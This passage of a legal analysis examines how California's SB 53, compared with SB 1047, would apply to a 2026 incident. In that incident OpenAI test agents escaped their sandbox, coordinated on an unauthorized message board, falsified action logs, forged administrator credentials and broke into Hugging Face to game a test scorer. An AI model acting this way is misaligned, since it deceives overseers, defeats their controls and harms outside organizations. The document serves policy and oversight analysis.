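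Under OpenAI's framework, whether the company files a report depends on what the law requires. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri later said that the company's response to the Hugging Face intrusion included a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This newer framework would cover far more events than SB 53's definition, most of them harmless, but identifying an event doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting it to the state.

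The legal force of such a promise also depends on where the company makes it. SB 53's penalty for broken commitments applies to those in the frontier AI framework, so breaking a stricter policy kept in a separate internal document doesn't violate that part of the act. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI disputes this in general terms, saying that it takes misalignment seriously and has been transparent about it.

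## How the wording changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to report certain events because they increased the risk of a disaster, even if they hurt nobody. The first version of SB 53's definition, from July 2025, also covered several kinds of events that hurt nobody. The Legislature had removed most of them by September. These changes help to settle some doubts about the enacted wording.

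### Incidents and critical harms in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the final text of SB 1047, which both houses passed at the end of August 2024. It used the term "artificial intelligence safety incident" for an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways:

1. A model acted autonomously in a way that no user had requested.
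2. Someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights "escaped".
3. Technical or administrative controls failed critically, including controls on who could modify the model.
4. Someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

These routes were broad, but the risk test limited what developers had to report. A chatbot that tells an unrequested joke has technically acted without a user's request, but its developer would not have had to report it because the joke doesn't make a critical harm more likely. The theft of a powerful model's weights would often have qualified immediately, because the thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

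SB 1047 defined a critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
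- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047 didn't define "mass casualties". It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them.

SB 1047 required a developer to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The reporting period could therefore begin before the developer had confirmed the incident, a possibility that SB 53 neither establishes nor rules out. If engineers found falsified logs on 3 June that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report was due on 6 June, even if the safety team had not finished its analysis.

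### Changes while SB 1047 was in the Legislature

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of 20 March 2024, five months before the final votes. That version already had the 72-hour limit, but developers would have reported to a new Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. The division would have published the reports in anonymized form. Under the final bill, developers would have reported to the Attorney General instead.

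The March text centered on a model's "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use the model to cause a listed harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. The final text replaced that comparison with a test of whether the model caused or materially enabled the harm, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

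The bill also came to cover more harms. The March version counted cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only if they caused at least $500 million in damage, and the final bill added mass casualties as an alternative. Under the March wording, an attack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of people but destroyed little property would have counted only under the catch-all for comparably severe threats.

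The final bill covered a narrower range of models than the March version, which included models that matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations, regardless of how much computing their own training used. The final bill removed that performance test and added a minimum training cost.

### The veto and the experts' advice

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his main reasons. He thought a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were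 developing.

The quoted passages don't criticize incident reporting or a reporting test based on risk. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. His veto therefore doesn't explain why SB 53 makes so many reports depend on an injury. Wiener's next bill also didn't follow all of Newsom's criticism, because it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

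After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025.

The report recommended a system of "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm from drugs and devices already in use. Developers would have to report AI incidents and users could do so voluntarily, a combination that the group argued would produce the most evidence. In a passage that the committee quoted in July 2025, the group also pointed out that governments monitoring other fields receive reports of near misses as well as medical complications and equipment malfunctions.

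SB 53 follows the recommended structure by requiring developers to report incidents and allowing members of the public to do so. The quoted passages don't specify which AI events should be reported, though the reference to near misses suggests that reporting should cover more than events that caused injury. The Legislature had to choose the events itself, and it revised its choice within two months.

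### The definition of July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 with no duty to report incidents. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan. Wiener added the reporting duty and the definition through amendments on 8 July, three weeks after the experts published their report. As a result, no Senate committee examined the definition, and the full Senate voted on it only once, when it accepted the Assembly's changes in September.

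The committee's July analysis reproduces the 8 July definition, which already listed the four categories of incident in their present order. Two required no harm. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights counted as an incident, as did any deception of the developer that subverted its controls or monitoring outside a test designed to elicit such deception. The loss-of-control category required harm, but financial harm was enough.

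At its hearing on 16 July, the committee broadened the definition further, with Wiener's agreement. In the definition of catastrophic risk, it lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also added a fifth type of incident, in which a model first reached a danger threshold that the developer had set in its own safety protocol.

Suppose a company's protocol set a threshold for helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model had crossed it, the company would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if nobody had misused the model or lost control of it.

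The committee drew the idea of thresholds from the companies' own documents. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for assistance with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that several tests placed its o3 and o4-mini models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee thought developers could report such results because they already measured their models this way.

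The 24-hour rule dates from the same hearing. New York's legislature had just passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline, and the committee asked whether 15 days was too slow and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. The committee kept the 15-day deadline for ordinary reports and added a requirement to warn law enforcement sooner.

### The cuts of September 2025

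The Assembly amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September. LegiScan lists no later amendment, so the 5 September version is the one that became law.

| Element | 8 July | 17 July, with the committee's amendments | 5 September, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights limb | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration, with or without harm | Same | The same acts, but only if death or bodily injury results |
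| Catastrophic-harm limb | Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Same | Same |
| Loss-of-control limb | Must cause death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception limb | Deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Same | Same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
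| Danger-threshold limb | None | A model first reaches a threshold in the developer's protocol | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models | Same | Frontier models only |
| Who must report | Developers past the 10^26 threshold | Developers past that threshold with revenue above $100 million | All frontier developers |
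| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent warning | None | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |

The catastrophic-harm part of the definition kept its wording throughout, but its scope changed along with the definition of catastrophic risk. The lower casualty figure widened that scope in July. In September the Legislature narrowed it by requiring a single incident and adding exclusions, such as one for publicly accessible information.

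One September change, unlike some others, was stricter on developers. From 17 July until 5 September, the bill would not have required a company with little revenue to report, even if it had trained a very powerful model. The amendments of 5 September extended the duty to every frontier developer. This may be another reason some summaries of the enacted law still limit the duty to large developers, which would have been correct a few weeks earlier. Even the Senate floor analysis of the 5 September text quoted an author's statement that reports would go to the Attorney General, although its own summary named the Office of Emergency Services.

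The next table applies the four versions to events in which nobody is physically injured, assuming that the law covers the model and its developer and that only the last event involves deception.

| Event | SB 1047 | 8 July | 17 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Reportable if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
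| An agent escapes its operator's control and destroys customer data worth $2 million | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A test shows for the first time that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable if the developer's protocol set that threshold | Not reportable |
| During everyday work, a model falsifies a monitoring log to hide that it skipped a formatting check | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |

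As the last event shows, the July text would have required a developer to report deception even about trivial matters, so Cal OES or the Attorney General might have received many reports that revealed little about serious danger. SB 1047 avoided this by applying its risk test to every kind of incident. The Legislature could have done the same in SB 53, but it added a risk test to the deception limb alone and an injury requirement to the weights limb.

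### Who asked for the narrower definition

The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Others dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't identify which opponent wanted the injury requirement or explain the reasoning behind it.

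The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. The committee reprinted much of their joint letter. The groups asked for flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a company might not know all the facts by then, and for at least 60 days to correct violations. The reprinted passages contain no request to limit reports to events that cause harm.

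The groups' silence on the injury requirement proves little, because their letter responds to the text of 5 September, which already contained it. They mention an earlier letter of 12 July, written when the bill contained the broader definition, but the September analysis doesn't reproduce that letter.

A letter from the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, comes closer to supporting an injury requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the 2 September version, the group objected that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it has "demonstrably done", and that the bill would divert resources from "actual, demonstrable harms" to hypothetical risks. But the group aimed these objections at the definition of catastrophic risk and at the safety protocols, and it didn't discuss which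 incidents developers should report.

Supporters don't seem to have considered the broader list excessive. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, described the July definition as a "tightly defined set" of incidents. Anthropic, which supported the bill in September, listed incident reporting among the bill's benefits and preferred disclosure to the technical mandates of SB 1047. It didn't ask for a narrower definition in its reprinted letter. At most, the record supports the inference that the Legislature added the injury requirement to satisfy opponents, probably from the technology industry.

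It is also unclear why reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. Cost may have mattered. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff positions, and said it couldn't carry out the bill without new funding. In July, the committee had also doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly to an emergency. Neither September analysis connects these concerns to the change.

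The Assembly made the last changes to the bill on Friday, 5 September, which left little time for debate. The committee held its hearing the following Thursday, and both houses had approved the bill by Saturday. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### What the deletions mean for the enacted text

Courts often give limited weight to what a staff member or a single legislator wrote about a bill, but changes in the bill's wording are stronger evidence of what the legislature intended. If a legislature removes a provision before passing a bill, a court will usually refuse to interpret the law as if the provision were still there.

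This principle applies most clearly to the part of the definition about model weights. In the July bill, theft of the weights was enough by itself. The Legislature then added a requirement of death or bodily injury, so nobody can plausibly argue that a theft is reportable just because it creates a danger. The instruction to construe the act liberally doesn't support that argument, because the July bill contained the same instruction and the Legislature still chose to exclude thefts that cause no death or injury.

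Deleting the fifth limb has a similar effect. Discovering a dangerous new ability in a model isn't a critical safety incident, even if the ability crosses a threshold in the developer's own published framework. A large developer may have to disclose the finding in a transparency report or in a summary for Cal OES, but the incident rules don't apply unless the model also does something that meets one of the four remaining limbs.

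SB 1047 listed the "inadvertent release" of weights, and SB 53 doesn't. This difference is weaker evidence about whether SB 53 covers accidental leaks, and it doesn't rule out that it does. The Legislature never deleted those words from SB 53, because no version of its incident definition from July onward contained them. Wiener may have thought that "unauthorized access" and "exfiltration" covered the same incidents in fewer words.

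#### From "limited" to "no meaningful" oversight

Some phrases can be traced through both bills. SB 1047 covered certain crimes by a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July version of SB 53 shortened this to "limited human intervention". The enacted definition of catastrophic risk uses "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" supervision matters when a criminal checks an agent's work once a day and corrects its worst mistakes. His supervision is limited, so the earlier wording would have applied. But that supervision may still be meaningful, and if so, the enacted wording doesn't apply. A developer that reads "no meaningful" to mean "limited" would report some events that the Legislature seems to have left out.

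SB 1047 ended its list of harms with a clause covering others of comparable severity. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct has no such clause, so a disaster that kills hundreds of people doesn't qualify merely because it is as bad as a chemical attack.

#### SB 1047's risk test in the deception limb

In September, the Legislature added words to the deception part of SB 53's definition that resemble SB 1047's general test. SB 1047 required an incident of any kind to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. Under SB 53, deception counts only if it occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

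SB 53 added the word "materially", which makes its test stricter because a small increase in risk isn't enough. But it requires the deception to *demonstrate* that the risk has increased, whereas SB 1047 required the incident itself to *increase* the risk. The new verb fits deception that only reveals an existing danger, which supports using the developer's last risk assessment as the baseline.

#### Explanations written for an earlier draft

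The committee's July and September analyses both say that incident reports should help people identify and mitigate potential harms before they become catastrophes. Readers can cite this sentence to support a broad interpretation, but it describes the July definition much better than the enacted one. Staff wrote it when stolen weights were reportable without an injury, and repeated it in September after the definition had changed to require one.

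The committee's example of an urgent incident, a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon," seems to support the wider reading of the catastrophic-harm limb. But the example first appeared alongside the proposal for the fifth limb, which would have covered some dangerous abilities before anyone used them. The committee may also have kept this example after the wording that explained it was dropped. This removes some of the support for the wider reading and slightly strengthens the threshold reading.

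The July amendment clarifies the phrase "as required by law" in the enacted 24-hour rule. The amendment used "in accordance with applicable law", which concerns how a developer gives the warning, and nothing in the September analysis suggests that the Legislature meant to change the rule's purpose. According to both analyses, a developer that has alerted law enforcement must still file its ordinary report and has 15 days to do so.

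The Labor Code's separate definition for whistleblowers is harder to explain. The July bill had no such definition in that part of the law, so the drafters must have added it later. The Labor Code definition covers stolen weights that lead to property damage, while the reporting definition doesn't. Perhaps the Legislature wanted to protect employees who worry about a wider range of events, or the drafters copied an intermediate version and forgot to update it.

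### Adoption in New York and Illinois

After both houses of New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in 2025, California's committee noted that the Act's definitions of risks and incidents were similar to those in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena report that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. The injury requirements that California's Legislature added in September 2025 have therefore spread to two other states. Courts there don't have to follow California's drafting history, and the argument from deleted words is weaker in a state whose own legislature may never have deleted them.

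## Applying the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was physically injured, so whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends mostly on the part of the definition that covers deception, the only part that doesn't require harm.

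### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the intrusion that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so it could estimate their full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to get a passing score without solving them. They got around the limits on internet access, exchanged messages without permission and eventually broke into Hugging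 Face. No human told them to do any of this.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

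| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and the company begins stopping the tests |
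| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also accessed four accounts on four other online services. On 10 August, John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data or of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. A transcript appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

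OpenAI was also a victim. By 19 July, the agents had full administrator access to a group of computers it used for research.

If the intrusion was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. The company said in August that its own security alert led to the discovery. That is hard to reconcile with the Attorney General's later complaint, according to which OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI knew by 20 July.

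### The three limbs that require harm

The weights limb is not met because nobody was injured. There is also little sign of the conduct it covers. OpenAI restricted access to the research model's weights after the intrusion, but it did not report that the agents had opened, changed or copied them. Hugging Face stores the weights of many other companies' models, and tampering with those weights could have met this limb if it had injured someone. The developer of the altered model would then have had to report the incident.

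OpenAI lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense. They acted against its restrictions for several days, and the company couldn't stop conduct it didn't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which the event probably doesn't meet because OpenAI could shut down the tests once it noticed the problem. Lindsay declined to classify the event at the hearing. He said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, and that the relevant factors include whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. The disagreement doesn't matter here because this part of SB 53's definition also requires death or bodily injury.

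The catastrophic-harm limb fits the agents' conduct more closely. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But no one died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so on the threshold reading the incident does not meet this limb.

On the wider reading, a smaller harm is enough if the intrusion carried a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. Agents with this much access might arguably have damaged software on which many companies rely, but there would also have to be a plausible route from Hugging Face's servers to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The published accounts describe stolen data and credentials, not destruction near that scale. The event probably fails this limb on both readings.

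### The deception limb as it looked in July

Arnold and Llerena also ruled out these three limbs. They examined the remaining limb in July, when OpenAI had published little more than a summary, and concluded that the event might satisfy some of its elements but that it was "far less clear" that it satisfied all of them.

They saw some evidence of deception, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might have just used every available means of solving the task, and it was unclear from the public accounts whether they had tried to hide their actions. Concealment matters because an agent that disobeys its developer by breaking out of its environment hasn't necessarily deceived anyone if it leaves a complete, accurate record.

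Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation exclusion arguably didn't apply. The test was supposed to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, and as far as they knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. One reason they gave was that the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far from the mass harm described in the statute. That reason is weaker than it looks, because this element concerns risk and doesn't require harm. If two airliners pass within 20 meters of each other, the near miss demonstrates a serious danger even though everyone lands safely. Their stronger argument is that breaking into a company to cheat on a test is several steps away from killing more than 50 people.

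### Whether the law excludes this kind of test

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly describes the reporting rules as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

The statute's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception provision, which KQED's summary of the law leaves out. If an agent had escaped from the same test and injured someone, the loss-of-control provision would still have applied.

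Even within the deception limb, the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned software. After July, Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. It would be odd to say that OpenAI designed the test to elicit conduct that its instructions ruled out.

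The exclusion depends on what the developer designed the test to do. The best argument for KQED's reading is that the test encouraged cheating. It combined impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and models with strong hacking skills, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But a test designed to measure what models can do may still encourage cheating if it is badly designed.

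Nobody asked the agents at OpenAI to escape, but KQED describes another test in which a researcher did request an escape. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a closed-off system and sent a message, as the researcher had asked, and then also found a way to reach the wider internet. There is a good argument that the exclusion would cover any deception the requested escape required, but a weaker argument that it would cover the additional steps.

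### What the August reports added

The reports published on 26 August answered some of the questions Arnold and Llerena left open. The evidence strengthens the case for most elements of the deception limb, but more for some than for others.

| Element | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | Effect of the August evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | Possible, but no public evidence on whether the agents hid their actions | Much stronger: agents falsified records and forged credentials |
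| Against the developer | Possible, since the agents tried to cheat on OpenAI's test | Stronger: the targets included OpenAI's scorer and internal systems |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | Possible, since the agents bypassed restrictions | Stronger, especially for controls |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguably met | Slightly stronger, because of the test's instructions |
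| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to satisfy | Somewhat stronger, but still open to dispute |

#### Falsified records

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. The agents shared methods for doing this, and one of the main coordinating agents assigned others to work on it.

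This is fairly direct evidence of deceptive techniques, though on a small scale. All the falsified entries the investigators noticed were short tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had used the method to hide a long series of actions, or that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of the main record by 13 July.

The agents' intended target was the automated scorer, which they expected to read their records and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the most serious examples he found was a malicious software change that an agent proposed with a misleading description.

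That finding gives a developer only a weak argument that the agents never deceived the developer itself. The scorer was OpenAI's own tool, and deceiving a developer's software should count as deceiving the developer. A failed attempt probably counts too, so it doesn't matter much that the scorer didn't perform the check the agents expected.

It is harder to say whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". Its job was to measure ability, not to supervise the agents. Faking a success makes an agent look more capable than it is, which would tend to make a developer more careful, whereas sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, has the opposite effect. But OpenAI had to rely on the same kind of records to find out what the agents had done, so falsifying them weakens that monitoring even if the agent does it only to get a better score.

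The investigators' evidence has limits, and a fuller account could be less favorable to OpenAI. They examined activity only up to 13 July and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts. They warned that this may have made their account of the agents' deceptive behavior too charitable.

#### Forged credentials

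OpenAI's timeline contains evidence that better fits this part of the definition. On 13 July, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services. A forged credential gives a system false information about who is requesting access, so using one is a deceptive technique under a functional definition of deception. The agents used it against their developer to defeat one of its controls.

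OpenAI could object that this reading treats ordinary hacking as deception. Intruders often use false credentials, and the Legislature may have been thinking of models that lie to the people supervising them. But the statute refers to deceptive "techniques", a broad word, and to controls as well as monitoring. This reading also would not make every break-in reportable, because the model must still have deceived its own developer in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

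#### The increase in risk

The best baseline is the developer's last assessment of the model, so OpenAI's comments on the intrusion are useful evidence. The company called the event "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August. It also wrote that the incident showed that hacking abilities seen in tests do apply in real-world settings. One of the outside investigators also called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, while stressing that this was a personal view. These comments indicate that both OpenAI and the investigator had learned that the danger was greater than they had thought.

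OpenAI's actions support the same conclusion. The company quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its largest planned training runs and began requiring closer monitoring of its most capable models. But taking precautions isn't an admission of legal liability, and a company shouldn't lose its legal argument for responding carefully.

A better argument for OpenAI is that these reactions concern the intrusion as a whole, while the limb covers only what the *deception* demonstrates. Most of the alarming facts involve hacking and cooperation among agents. The falsified records were small experiments by agents trying to pass a test, which is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. The forged credentials are more serious because they were part of a series of events in which agents gained wider control over their developer's own computers, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes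 evading the developer's control.

OpenAI also found in tests that a model's tendency to compromise its surroundings could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and safeguards of the public version of ChatGPT. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the risk from internal research, where OpenAI had been running the models without those protections.

The August evidence probably satisfies every element of the definition except the last, on which the arguments are close. A developer could reasonably conclude that the agents' deception, as distinct from their hacking, didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the case for reporting is now at least as strong as the case against it, and a cautious developer would have filed a report. Even if OpenAI didn't have the essential facts until it published them on 26 August, its deadline to report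 would have been 10 September.

### The state's position

At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who runs Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, whether the agency had received any reports through its portal. Snow didn't give a number but replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

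Snow didn't go through the parts of the definition or explain which threshold he meant. He introduced the point as something Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned. She then listed the requirements as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Neither of them mentioned deception in this exchange, although the deception part was the only one the event had a serious chance of meeting.

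Other descriptions of the law at the hearing had the same gap. The committees' background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan also suggested earlier in the hearing that a loss of control would need to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for catastrophic risk, but one injured person is enough under the loss-of-control part of the definition.

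The state's conclusion may still have been right given what it knew at the time. Snow spoke 16 days before the August reports, and Arnold and Llerena had also doubted that the event met the definition. But a statement at a hearing isn't a formal ruling, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to issue a binding interpretation of the definition.

Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily, not because existing law required disclosure. He said his office had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, was writing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents, and was still evaluating the law's thresholds. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than it could from SB 53 reports.

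Cal OES didn't publicly change its position after the August reports. In an article that discusses those reports, Mission Local quotes a spokesperson saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the definition.

### The Attorney General's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his own investigation of the intrusion, which led him to sue OpenAI in November. The complaint relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the state can pursue OpenAI over the attack even if it was not a critical safety incident.

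The case may therefore end without a court deciding what the deception limb means, but it could still produce relevant evidence. The investigators from METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of the company's own investigation, but Bonta's complaint deals directly with what OpenAI noticed before the attack. If the lawsuit reveals more serious attempts to mislead OpenAI's staff, that would strengthen the argument that the company should have reported the incident.

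### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because the bill had several triggers.

SB 1047 would have been in force by the time of the intrusion. Its duty to report incidents would have begun on 1 January 2025, because a California bill signed in September normally takes effect the following 1 January and the final text set no later date for incident reports. The annual outside audits would have started a year later. The research model would probably have qualified under the bill, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million.

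Two of SB 1047's four types of incident fit the facts. The agents acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, since their instructions limited them to the assigned software. OpenAI's technical controls also failed in a way most people would call critical. The bill didn't require deception, and its definition of an incident didn't exclude evaluations.

Wiener's claim is less certain under the bill's risk test, which requires that the intrusion demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. OpenAI could have argued that the event only revealed abilities the models already had. The reply is that the intrusion itself made serious damage more likely while it lasted, because hundreds of agents obtained stolen credentials, shared methods of attack and gained control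 of computers they weren't supposed to reach.

That reply is persuasive, but cheating on a test is still far from a disaster on that scale. SB 1047 probably would have covered the intrusion. It fits better than SB 53, mainly because under SB 1047 the increase in risk could come from the whole event and didn't have to be "material".

OpenAI would have had several possible reporting deadlines, because the bill's 72-hour period could begin before a developer had confirmed an incident.

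| Possible start of the 72 hours | Report due | What the state would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, when a team noticed unauthorized messages and internet access | Late May or early June | More than a month's warning before the attack |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security investigation | 8 July | About three days' warning before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | 23 July | A formal report two days after OpenAI's public disclosure |

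The safest choice is the date in July when OpenAI understood the attack, because the risk test is easiest to satisfy by then. But the state would have learned little from a report filed on 23 July that OpenAI hadn't already announced. Earlier reports would have been much more valuable, but the earlier dates are harder to justify. In late May, the team had seen agents break rules, which isn't obviously evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties. By 5 July, the security staff knew that agents had caused an outage and had found a way to gain greater privileges, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

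SB 1047 would therefore have made a report much more likely, but the report might not have reached the state before the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have helped prevent such incidents through mandatory audits and other precautions. Those measures could have helped even if the report had arrived too late.

### Other intrusions disclosed in 2026

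In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other companies' silence didn't prove they had had none. By the August hearing, Snow could add Meta to the list of developers that had disclosed such failures.

Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's hadn't broken out of a closed environment. An outside company that ran the test had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the real organizations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru also said that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, so its conduct couldn't be a critical safety incident.

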